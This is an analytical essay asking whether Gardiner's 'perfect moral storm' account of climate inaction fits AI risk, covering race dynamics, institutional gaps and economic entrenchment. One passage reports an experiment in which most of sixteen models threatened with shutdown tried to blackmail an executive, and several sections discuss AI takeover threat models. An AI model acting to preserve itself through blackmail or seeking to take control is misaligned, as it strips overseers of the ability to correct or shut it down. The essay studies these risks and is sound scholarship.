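# AI risk as a "perfect moral storm": how far the comparison with climate change holds

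## Gardiner's account of climate change as a perfect moral storm

The perfect moral storm is an account of why people may fail to act on a grave collective danger even when they understand it. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, developed it for climate change, first in a 2006 article and then in a 2011 book. Other writers have since applied the idea, or a similar one, to artificial intelligence. Can an explanation of humanity's failure on climate also explain a failure to control the risks of advanced AI, or are the two problems only superficially similar?

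In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a 2026 reply to critics, Gardiner listed AI among plausible perfect moral storms, alongside nuclear proliferation, long-lived nuclear waste, intensive agriculture, financial deregulation and ocean acidification, but gave no argument for including it. Others have gone further, in different directions. Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, uses the same image but worries about moral complacency, in which opaque systems, too much trust in machines and unclear responsibility lull people into giving up decisions they ought to make themselves. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, compares climate change with the loss of human control over AI, and complains that governments have built large institutions for climate but almost nothing comparable for AI. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*,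 argue more broadly that environmental ethicists have something to teach people who work on the ethics of AI. Some parts of Gardiner's own argument may apply to AI and others may not.

### What makes a storm perfect

*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner 2006) takes the phrase "perfect storm" from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught in three severe storms at once, with fatal results. Gardiner defines a perfect storm as an unusual convergence of independently harmful factors that is likely to cause substantial and possibly catastrophic harm. A perfect moral storm is a convergence of factors that threaten our ability to behave ethically. For climate change, he identifies three such factors, which he calls the global, intergenerational and theoretical storms.

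Gardiner's claim concerns the process of making climate policy. He sets aside the substantive ethical questions, such as how low to cap the world's emissions and how to divide the emissions allowed under the cap. Even if philosophers settled every such question, he argues, people might still not act on the answers, because the structure of the problem gives them strong reasons not to and easy ways of hiding this from themselves.

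Schmidtz and Shahar (2026) object in *We never had Paris* that talk of a perfect storm implies a rare event, as if global cooperation would normally be within reach. In their view, diplomats normally fail to solve problems this difficult. Gardiner partly agrees. He had already dropped the word "unusual" from most of his later writing because it can mean either "not routine" or "unlikely", and his argument never depended on the storm's being unlikely. He sees the core of the problem as a set of "basic standing threats", permanent features of human affairs that will surface more often as humanity develops. He expects most real cases to be "degenerate", his term for impure cases in which one of the storms is weak or missing.

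This makes the account easier to extend beyond climate, but also easier to apply too loosely. Almost any international dispute with delayed harms could count as a weak case. Gardiner notes that many issues societies face involve none of the storms, others involve one or two, and some involve all of them only faintly. Climate change stands out because all of them are strong. So a similarity between AI and climate change on one or two points would settle very little, and the comparison should test how strongly all the storms converge in AI.

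### The global storm

Gardiner traces the global and intergenerational storms to the same three characteristics of climate change, viewed across space in the first case and across time in the second. Dispersion of causes and effects means that the harm occurs in a different place or at a different time from its cause. Fragmentation of agency means that a vast number of people and institutions produce the outcome without a common decision-making structure. Institutional inadequacy means that the world lacks institutions able to make them act together.

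The spatial reading is the familiar one. Carbon dioxide from any point on the Earth's surface affects the climate everywhere, so an emitter bears only a small part of the harm. The main actors are states, and above them there is neither a world government nor any effective looser system of global governance. Scholars of international relations usually model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. Gardiner puts it for pollution in two claims, which in slightly shortened form run:

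- PD1: Cooperation is collectively rational. Every agent would rather have everyone restrict pollution than have no one do so.
- PD2: Refusal is individually rational. An agent who is free to choose does better by not restricting its own pollution, whatever the others do.

A made-up example shows how PD1 and PD2 can both hold. Suppose each of ten countries can cut emissions in a way that loses it 3 units and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. If all ten cut, each gains 7 units (10 minus 3). If none does, each gains nothing, so every country prefers the first outcome to the second, as PD1 requires. But a country that cuts gives up 3 units and gets back only 1 from its own cut. Cutting therefore leaves it 2 units worse off whatever the other nine do, as PD2 requires. If all ten governments reason correctly about their own interests, they all refuse to cut, and each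 misses out on the 7 units.

When the thing at stake is a common resource, such as the atmosphere, the usual name is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's: a tragedy of the commons. Gardiner finds this diagnosis oddly encouraging. People do solve commons problems, particularly when they also deal with each other on other matters, as states do over trade and security. The standard remedy is for the parties to agree on enforceable penalties, Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In the example above, a fine of more than 2 units for refusing would make the cut each country's best choice. What stands in the way is institutional inadequacy, since the bodies that can enforce anything are mostly national. Even so, every state would gain from a regime that stopped free riding, so every state has a motive to help build one. (Whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right game is in dispute; the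 philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler, for instance, also recommend the stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others will.)

Gardiner then adds three conditions that make agreement harder than in the basic model. One is scientific uncertainty, which weakens PD1. While nobody can confidently predict how the damage will affect particular countries, a government may wonder whether its country would do well in a warmer world, or at least better than its rivals, and so whether it can get away with contributing less.

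The causes of climate change also lie deep in the economy. Existing societies run on energy from fossil fuels, so deep cuts in their use threaten rich and politically powerful people and raise uncomfortable questions for everyone else about how to live. Uncertainty further discourages action, because the social burdens of acting look large and concrete while those of inaction look vague, and people facing that choice tend to stay with what they have.

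Skewed vulnerabilities are the remaining condition. Rich countries have produced most of the emissions, poor countries stand to suffer most, and the poor are badly placed to hold the rich to account. Gardiner (2026), in *We Never Had Paris*, gives the example of Bangladesh. It is acutely exposed to coastal flooding, but its emissions per head are so low that it would already comply with a global cut of 50 to 80 per cent. According to the 2006 article, a rich state that acts on climate also concedes that international norms of responsibility exist, and so invites attention to global poverty, human rights violations and other matters it may prefer to leave alone.

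### The intergenerational storm

Gardiner thinks the same characteristics create a more serious problem when they extend across time. Human-caused climate change lags far behind its causes because sea level responds over centuries and carbon dioxide, the most important greenhouse gas that people emit, stays in the air for a very long time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put a molecule's average stay at roughly 5 to 200 years. Gardiner thinks this range obscures how much longer some of the carbon remains, and cites the climate scientist David Archer, whose best estimates are that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after 1,000 years, 10 to 15 per cent after 10,000 years and 7 per cent after 100,000 years, with a mean lifetime of 30,000 to 35,000 years. Archer suggested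 summarising this for the public as "hundreds of years, plus 25% that sticks around for ever".

The figures have held up well. In his recent work, Gardiner quotes the IPCC's 2021 estimates that 15 to 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere after 1,000 years, and 10 to 25 per cent after about 10,000. The same assessment tentatively projects that sea level will rise 2 to 3 metres over 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 19 to 22 metres if it stops at 5°C.

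Gardiner draws out three effects of the lag:

- Resilience. People have no practical way to take large quantities of carbon dioxide back out of the air, so they cannot easily reverse the upward trend. Anyone who wants to stabilise concentrations must plan well ahead, and each delay reduces what later action can achieve.
- Backloading. The warming that people experience today comes mainly from emissions some time in the past. This obscures the link between cause and effect, and it means that by the time people notice that things are bad they have already committed themselves to much more change. By 2000, on the estimates Gardiner cites, the world had committed itself to at least 0.5°C, and perhaps more than 1°C, beyond the 0.6°C that scientists had then observed.
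- Deferral. The full effects of today's emissions will arrive long after today's decisions. Politicians who think in election cycles are ill suited to such a problem. Worse, the people who enjoy the cheap energy are mostly alive now, and many of those who will pay for it are not.

Because the effects of emissions are deferred, climate change is a conflict of interest between generations and not only a problem of foresight. The prisoner's dilemma reading hides this conflict because it treats each country as a single agent that looks after its citizens in perpetuity. If governments instead favour the people alive today, agency is also fragmented across generations, which is worse than fragmentation across states. States could in principle unite and act as one agent, but generations that live at different times cannot, and can at best act as if they were one.

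To isolate the difficulty Gardiner imagines generations that do not overlap at all, and calls the result the Pure Intergenerational Problem. It too consists of two claims, here again shortened:

- PIP1: Cooperation is collectively rational for most generations. Almost every generation would rather have all generations restrict pollution than have all of them overpollute.
- PIP2: Refusal is individually rational for every generation. Each one, when its turn comes to decide, does better by overpolluting, whatever the others do.

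Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generation that overpollutes gains 1 unit and makes each later generation lose 3 units.

| Generation | If all restrict pollution | If all overpollute |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Third | 0 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 − 9 = −8 |

Every generation after the first would prefer that all generations show restraint (PIP1). But each generation gains its 1 unit by overpolluting, whatever earlier and later generations do (PIP2).

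Gardiner considers this worse than the prisoner's dilemma in two respects. First, everybody gains from an agreement in the example of the ten countries, but here the first generation has no reason to join one, because it would lose 1 unit by restraining itself and gain nothing. Second, once the first generation has refused, the next one is in the same position. It cannot undo the damage it has inherited, so it too would only lose by restraining itself. Each later generation refuses in turn, although all of them would have preferred universal restraint.

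The intergenerational problem also differs from an ordinary commons problem in its remedies. The ten countries could agree on a fine and, if they lack a body to collect it, set one up. People who never coexist cannot fine each other, trade favours, appeal to reciprocity or threaten to withdraw from some other arrangement, so they lack everything that makes ordinary commons problems tractable. Because the problems differ in structure and in the policies that could help, Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, rejects the label "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma" that some writers use.

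One objection is that real generations overlap and parents care about their children. Gardiner grants that overlap complicates the picture but does not think it removes the problem. In an interview with Pedruelo (2015), *Short-term Goodies versus Long-term Harm*, he also says that people do care about later generations, but that existing institutions run on short-term economic considerations and do not reflect that concern. On that reading, the model's assumption that each generation cares only for itself describes the behaviour that institutions reward rather than what people want. This is a somewhat different theory of the failure, and a more hopeful one, because better institutions would bring out a concern that people already have.

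Delay also makes the inherited problem bigger, which the simple model leaves out. When Gardiner wrote the 2006 article, carbon dioxide emissions had more than quadrupled since 1950 and were growing by about 2 per cent a year, which compounds to 22 per cent in ten years. Meanwhile, companies and states invest in more fossil fuel infrastructure, which raises the cost of changing course later. Gardiner adds that a generation that does nothing may harm later generations whom earlier action would have spared altogether. It may also leave its successors in such a desperate position that they have to harm others in self-defence, for example by emitting still more to cope with a climate that has crossed some threshold.

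If leaders care only about present citizens, they may well negotiate a treaty that solves the commons problem as those citizens see it, with modest emissions cuts that slow warming over the next few decades. They may then describe the treaty as a victory for future generations. Gardiner calls such treaties shadow solutions, and argues that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 are both examples.

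The record partly supports Gardiner. He cites the United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 report, which found that global emissions reached a new high in 2024, 2.3 per cent above the year before, and that current policies leave a one in ten chance of exceeding 3.3°C of warming. But the same report defends the Paris Agreement, partly because projected future emissions have fallen since 2015. Gardiner replies that a shadow solution would be expected to deliver some progress, and that governments might have done much of it without Paris. This is a fair reply, but if partial success also fits his account, only very substantial progress of the right kind could count against it, and people will disagree about what qualifies.

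The ozone layer offers a cleaner comparison. States agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and the agreement worked. When Pedruelo asked about this, Gardiner answered that the ozone problem was nowhere near as intergenerational, as one would expect if the time lag defeats climate policy. But he also allowed that the two problems may differ for political and economic reasons, so the case suggests that the lag matters without separating its effect from those of other differences.

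### The tyranny of the contemporary

The 2011 book has a chapter on the "tyranny of the contemporary", which has become Gardiner's main name for the intergenerational threat. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, restates the model without mentioning pollution. The model has a sequence of groups, each in its own period, with no shared members. Each group cares only about what happens in its own period and can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can engage in "front-loaded activities", which benefit the group now and burden others later. Every group will go ahead even when the benefits are modest and the burdens severe, so the burdens pile up, and the tenth group suffers from the choices of all nine before it.

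The arithmetic is the same as in the Pure Intergenerational Problem, and Gardiner says that the idealised model is the same too. This version is more general because anything with early benefits and late costs can take the place of carbon dioxide. Gardiner also holds that the pattern can appear over various timescales, not only lifetimes, and inside nations, governments, corporations and families. Nobody has to intend it. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner writes that successive generations exploit the future, "albeit perhaps unintentionally".

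Gardiner also makes broader claims about the tyranny of the contemporary in his 2022 essay than he did in 2006. He now ranks it with dictatorship and the tyranny of the majority as a permanent danger that political institutions ought to guard against, whether or not a particular crisis is under way. His own proposal is a global constitutional convention for future generations. He also uses the idea to test moral theories. If a theory permits a group to impose severe burdens on its successors for modest benefits, he counts that as a reason to reject it.

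The harm need not be catastrophic for the charge to apply. The philosopher Anja Karnein has proposed that new institutions should deal only with extreme threats, those that would force later people to spend most of their creative energies on averting a disaster left to them by others. Gardiner answers with the case of a "squandering generation", which inherits a thriving society and could maintain it with very little sacrifice, but runs it down for its own consumption and leisure, stopping just short of Karnein's threshold. He judges this outrageous and expects most readers to agree, as they probably do. But the example works because the squanderers know what they are doing and have no better motive than laziness, and few real generations are so plainly at fault. It is harder to condemn people who impose a risk on their successors while sincerely hoping to benefit them, as many who burn fuel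 to escape poverty do.

### Weak theories, other species and moral corruption

Gardiner gives the theoretical storm the least space in the 2006 article. He holds that even our best theories have severe difficulties with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, nonhuman animals and nature, and "contingent persons", people whose existence depends on what we choose to do. Climate change involves all of these at once. His central example of these difficulties is mainstream economics. A cost-benefit analysis of climate policy needs estimates of damage over very long periods and a rate at which to discount them, and Gardiner doubts that anyone can supply these reliably enough to guide a decision.

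He later added a fourth, "the ecological storm". According to the review of *A Perfect Moral Storm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the 2011 book already includes it but treats it too thinly. In his recent work, Gardiner treats it alongside the other three. He says that climate change "crosses species boundaries" and speaks of a "tyranny of humanity", in which people pass the burdens of their activities on to the rest of nature much as one generation passes them on to the next.

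Gardiner expects moral corruption where the three storms meet, by which he means distorted reasoning about a problem that suits those who benefit from inaction. He lists eight forms of it, including distraction and hypocrisy. Because climate change is complex, someone who would rather not act can always dwell on an aspect that seems to excuse delay, such as scientific uncertainty, and ignore one that seems to demand action. This lets people exploit future generations without admitting it, even to themselves. In 2006 Gardiner thought that moral corruption might matter more in practice than any of the three storms.

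Gardiner extends the suspicion to his fellow theorists. The prisoner's dilemma has dominated academic work on climate change. The model assumes that states faithfully represent all their future citizens, so it leaves out the question of whether the living are exploiting the unborn. Gardiner suggests that this omission is convenient for the living and may help explain the model's popularity, though he gives no direct evidence. Theorists also had innocent reasons to use the model, since it is simple and had already been applied to many other environmental problems.

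### Misaligned AI and its developers

Applying Gardiner's account to AI requires a danger to replace climate change and agents to replace the emitters. The danger is catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend. The catastrophe would come if such systems became capable enough to take control from humans permanently, perhaps causing human extinction. According to Chatonsky, it is enough that a system can act directly in the world and values something more than human wellbeing; it need not be malicious. Chatonsky cites a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put sixteen leading models into a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown; most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The agents are the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems, including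 Anthropic and OpenAI.

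## The case that advanced AI is the same kind of problem

Frontier developers have already faced a choice much like the one Gardiner describes. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Nobody could enforce the request, and the labs carried on. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, compares them to subway passengers who let others pay the fares. A company that pauses its experiments makes AI development safer for everybody, including rivals who get ahead by continuing theirs.

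Juvshik calls climate change "a particularly close parallel" because neither greenhouse gases nor the risks of AI stay in the country they come from. If the United States restrained its own companies, China and Japan could continue their programmes, much as some countries can go on emitting while others cut. Juvshik concludes that the only rules that would work are enforceable ones backed by heavy fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

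This is PD1 and PD2 with caution in place of emissions cuts. The approach was already familiar. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021) summarised a review of the subject that de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum. But Juvshik mostly assumes PD2 rather than arguing for it, and his main example of harm is misinformation, which a company can cause and survive. It is less clear that a company does best by pressing on when it might lose everything along with everyone else, so the payoffs in that case need separate study.

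Juvshik does not draw on Gardiner. Even so, each part of Gardiner's global storm has a plausible counterpart in AI.

### Dispersed harm, divided agents and weak institutions

Like carbon dioxide, an AI system able to take control from humans permanently would harm people in every country, whoever built it. Its developers would suffer too, but their losses would be a tiny part of the total, so a developer who weighs only its own losses will take far too much risk.

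Lesser harms also cross borders. Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, which lets anyone run them. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the safeguards on these "open-weight" models are easier to disable or remove, which makes advanced AI more useful to malicious actors (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The developer's home government has no practical way to recall the copies.

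Agency is fragmented in AI development because no common authority directs the developers or the investors, chip makers, data-centre operators and governments they depend on. In November 2026 a group of California nonprofits asked a court to stop the development or deployment of more capable AI systems. The complaint names seven legal entities in five groups of developers, according to a report linked from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Even if the nonprofits won, a Californian court could do little about a laboratory in China. However, seven defendants are far fewer than the world's emitters, so agreement may be easier.

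Institutional inadequacy is the easiest of Gardiner's three characteristics to find in AI. No binding international treaty covers the loss of control over AI, as Chatonsky points out, and existing safeguards are mainly voluntary company commitments and a few underfunded national safety institutes. Chatonsky proposes an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC but independent of the labs and reporting perhaps every six months. On Gardiner's account, this would leave the main gap, enforcement, open. The IPCC has no power to penalise anyone, and a similar panel for AI might persuade governments that they face a common danger without stopping them from free riding.

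### Uncertain odds, committed money and unequal exposure

Gardiner's first aggravating condition, scientific uncertainty, is more severe for AI than for climate. Chatonsky cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* cites one estimate of 20 per cent for AI systems killing humanity and running the world themselves, and another of 40 per cent for an AI takeover. It also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks loss of control is more than 90 per cent likely if companies remain free to launch superintelligent systems without prior approval. These estimates are of somewhat different events, but that hardly explains so wide a range.

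Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, explain why the disagreement is so hard to settle. A catastrophe on this scale has no precedent, so every estimate of its probability is subjective and nobody can check it against experience. They also set out the usual argument for the danger step by step:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
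2. They might then be unable to control it.
3. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so an uncontrollable system might have goals that conflict with human values.
4. Almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, such as improving itself, and some of these would work against human interests.

The conclusion is that people *could* build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Someone can accept every step of the argument and still think the chance is one in a thousand.

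Some of the doubts have weakened since 2021. Vold and Harris had to consider whether an AI system would ever try to improve itself. By February 2026, as Chatonsky notes, OpenAI was crediting one of its models with an important part in its own development. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. This is evidence that the control problem is real, but it does not establish how likely that problem is to end in catastrophe. A government that wants to continue developing AI can still call catastrophe improbable. If it believes that, it sees AI development as a race to win, even if others see a shared loss to avoid. Uncertainty therefore undermines PD1, as Gardiner says it does for climate change.

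The second condition is that the activity has deep roots in the economy. Anthropic offers unusually clear evidence because it had to disclose its finances before its public share sale. EconoTimes reports that the company's filing of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and expects nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, which is slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in those twelve months.

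Anthropic therefore has to grow. Some of its contracts may require it to pay even for computing capacity it does not use. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If Anthropic stopped building stronger models and its rivals did not, it could keep selling its existing models, but customers might well move to better ones, and Anthropic would still have to pay its bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts so that it can pay if demand disappoints. That may protect it in a weak market, but stopping alone could cost it more than a weak market would.

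Anthropic is part of a much larger investment boom. The Bank of England says AI investment has supported global growth, but it calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar, the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments already exceed $4 trillion. If chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the industry's bond issues exceed government borrowing in some large rich countries, including Britain.

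The Bank is worried about a financial crisis, not an AI takeover, but its analysis supports the comparison with fossil fuels. It thinks the commitments could come under strain if expectations of future AI revenue fell. A treaty that slowed AI development would lower those expectations, so lenders and shareholders would have reason to oppose it, as would governments that count on the growth.

AI development is less entrenched than fossil fuels. Cutting emissions rapidly means replacing energy that homes and factories use today, whereas halting the development of stronger models would leave existing ones running. Much of what investors would lose is income they expect but have not yet earned. But each new contract makes a halt more expensive. Development also continues by default, because companies that have paid for computing capacity will use it unless someone stops them.

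Skewed vulnerabilities, the third condition, are harder to show for AI. If misaligned AI drove humanity extinct, the rich would die with the poor, so no country would be especially vulnerable in the way Bangladesh is to climate change. Countries differ more in their influence over the risk. A country without a frontier developer cannot reduce the risk by restraining its own companies, and it may have little to offer the countries that could.

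Such countries may already be bearing one cost. The Bank says AI companies may now be borrowing enough to push up real interest rates around the world, Morningstar reports, which would make loans more expensive for governments and households that have no part in the race. This would hurt poor countries with large debts, but far less than losing a coastline would.

Gardiner's point that a rich state sets awkward precedents when it acts on climate carries over to AI more easily. A government that let foreigners limit its AI companies because those companies put other countries at risk would find it harder to reject the same argument about its emissions.

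### Catastrophe by accumulation

The comparison is still weak in one respect, because climate change results from billions of small contributions, while an AI takeover might need only one system from one company. But in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another route to catastrophe that looks more like climate change. Most writers have assumed what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

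The disruptions are harms that people usually discuss as AI ethics issues. Kasirzadeh names six kinds: unaccountable and opaque systems, unfair decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and environmental stability. Kasirzadeh compares their build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

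If Kasirzadeh is right, the risk from AI has dispersed causes in Gardiner's sense. No company has to do anything catastrophic, and each can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. But the analogy is incomplete, because carbon dioxide from every source mixes in one atmosphere, where scientists can measure it, while misinformation and lost privacy have no common unit. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Until someone can estimate that threshold, nobody can set a cap on these harms as governments might on emissions.

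In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) is more precise about how such harms might combine. Bales divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm; these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects; and the total will be enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The second claim might hold, for instance, if a cyberattack closed hospitals after disinformation had taught people to distrust official instructions about where to go instead.

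Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, falling wages and unemployment. Some of these require a malicious user, while others arise from ordinary commercial choices. To save money, for example, a firm may replace staff with AI that makes more mistakes. Bales also describes systemic harms, which fit fragmentation of agency well because they emerge from the actions of many agents and not from any one agent or event.

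Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve attention, much as NASA engineers study how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. The argument also assumes that, over the coming decades, power stays divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues an insatiable goal by extreme means.

The last assumption is a problem for the comparison with climate change. It excludes the kind of system in the best-known takeover scenarios, so the AI catastrophe that most resembles climate change is not the one that worries most people who fear misaligned AI. A defender can reply that the dangers are connected, because a society already weakened by smaller harms would be worse at preventing a takeover. That is reasonable, but it makes the accumulated harms only a contributing cause of a takeover. One developer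 might still take the final step, and stopping that developer is a different task from restraining millions of polluters.

### Kaas's technological storm

*The perfect technological storm* is the closest thing to a published adaptation of Gardiner's account. Kaas adopts Gardiner's definition of a perfect moral storm almost word for word, and adds that the converging factors also threaten meaningful human control over the results of using AI.

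Kaas is concerned with machines that are presented as able to replace people entirely and to exercise what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls "judgment". Smith distinguishes judgment from "reckoning", the power to calculate. In Kaas's view AI systems reckon extremely well but lack the ethical commitments that human judgment involves. People who hand their decisions to these systems may therefore get impressive calculations without anyone taking moral responsibility for the outcome.

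Opacity, too much trust in machines (which psychologists call automation bias) and unclear responsibility tempt people to leave decisions to AI that they should make themselves. For example, a doctor might use an AI system to choose treatments without being able to follow how it reaches its recommendations. Because the recommendations are usually right, the doctor gradually stops checking them. When a patient is harmed, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer can each blame one of the others. Eventually the doctor stops thinking of these decisions as their own, which is the moral complacency that worries Kaas.

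The doctor's complacency is a recognisable danger, but it does not depend on conflicts of interest between countries or generations. It could arise even if the world had only one hospital and later generations never felt the effects. Kaas's three problems would be solved if every AI system were transparent, users trusted each one exactly as far as they should, and everyone knew whom to blame for its mistakes. Even then, each developer might do better by building a dangerous system before its rivals did. Clearer explanations and better training would help the doctor, but the developers would need some way to restrain one another.

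Complacency also differs from moral corruption because complacent people stop thinking about a decision, while corrupt reasoning can involve a lot of thought, all aimed at reaching a convenient answer.

Kaas replaces the challenges to ethical action that Gardiner chose, and so cannot rely on Gardiner's conclusions about free riding and the exploitation of later generations, which depend on those particular challenges. This holds even if, as Kaas could answer, Gardiner's framework allows for other storms. Gardiner does describe the framework as pluralistic, because it brings together several distinct challenges.

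In *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022) identify five conditions that create the storm: AI's power and invisibility, poor public understanding, rapid deployment, too little regulation, and a gap between the principles of trustworthy AI and actual practice. Weak regulation resembles the institutional inadequacy that Gardiner describes. But the list does not explain why parties who understood the danger would still refuse to cooperate, which Gardiner's account is meant to explain.

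### What the case has to assume

Dahlgren thinks AI safety, like climate policy, is held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of technical solutions. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who once thought preventing misalignment would take fundamental new insights. Shlegeris now thinks about forty measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. Chatonsky is less hopeful, because nobody has a reliable scientific method for checking whether a highly capable system is really aligned. If Chatonsky is right, even perfect cooperation might not make such systems safe, though it could still keep people from building them.

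Either way, the case for treating AI as a perfect moral storm needs several premises:

- Some form of restraint would greatly reduce the danger, even if the only one that works is not building the most capable systems.
- Developers and governments would all prefer joint restraint to a race without limits, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.
- Much of the risk falls on people who have no say in the decision. For the intergenerational storm, the people who gain must also be able to pass the costs to those who come later.
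- The parties are too numerous or too distrustful to reach an agreement that they can enforce.
- Institutions cannot learn and adapt before a catastrophe becomes unavoidable.
- Ethical theory gives too little guidance about such risks, and the people who profit from continuing use the resulting doubt to excuse themselves.

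## The case that the comparison with climate change misleads

A developer that caused human extinction would also destroy itself, unlike a factory that leaves its waste to people downstream. This is a problem for the claim that every developer does better by racing, whatever the others do. Critics of the comparison with climate change also say that the two problems need different remedies, that AI may greatly benefit later generations, and that free riding explains little even about climate policy.

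### Developers share the danger

Matthew Barnett pressed the point about shared danger in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He was responding to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains. The essay calls the race to AGI a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately think the race is mad but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

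Barnett's argument rests on an economic model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a social planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow quickly but might kill everyone. Let *g* be the yearly growth, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction, *N* the number of people, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

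*δ* × *N* × *v* ≤ *g* × *N*

Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the average American today. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent, a year of AI costs each person the equivalent of 6 per cent of a year's consumption but raises consumption by 10 per cent, so the planner keeps using AI. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost rises to 12 per cent and the planner stops at once.

*N* appears on both sides and cancels out, so an engineer who cares only about her own life and income would stop at the same point as a planner who cares about everyone, provided she shares in the growth like everyone else. Barnett thinks AI developers are roughly in her position. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would be widely shared, and a catastrophe would kill the developers too and wipe out billions of dollars of their equity. If they seem to be racing, it is because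 they disagree about the facts. On Jones's figures, someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent continues and someone who puts it at 2 per cent stops, and neither is exploiting the other.

But Jones's planner has no rivals, and rivalry makes private interests diverge from social ones. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the first company to reach an important capability can expect to gain market share, the best staff and data, and the power to set industry standards. Much of this is taken from other companies, so it is not a gain for society as a whole.

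A made-up example shows how this can restore the dilemma. Suppose two labs each value their survival at 100 units. A lab that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, an expected loss of 5 units for each lab. Racing also improves its position against the other lab by 8 units, either by putting it ahead or by keeping it from falling behind. Each lab therefore gains 3 units by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 10 units. If that improvement in position were worth 4 units instead of 8, neither lab would race.

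The size of the reward for being ahead therefore matters. A later commenter in the same exchange, apparently Barnett again, accepts that a small lead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, but doubts that this makes development much faster than society should want. The commenter adds that some incentives push toward slower development, since politicians who slow AI down can take the credit at home while the whole world shares the losses.

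Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes almost the opposite view. In Tan's model, the first to deploy AGI wins nearly everything, but a catastrophe ruins leader and follower equally, so the loss cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Competitors therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss, and making the catastrophe larger does not deter them. This result depends on a rival who will deploy regardless. In the example of the two labs, the risk that the other lab creates cancels out, but the risk that a lab adds by racing does not, and a lab would stop if that added risk were large enough.

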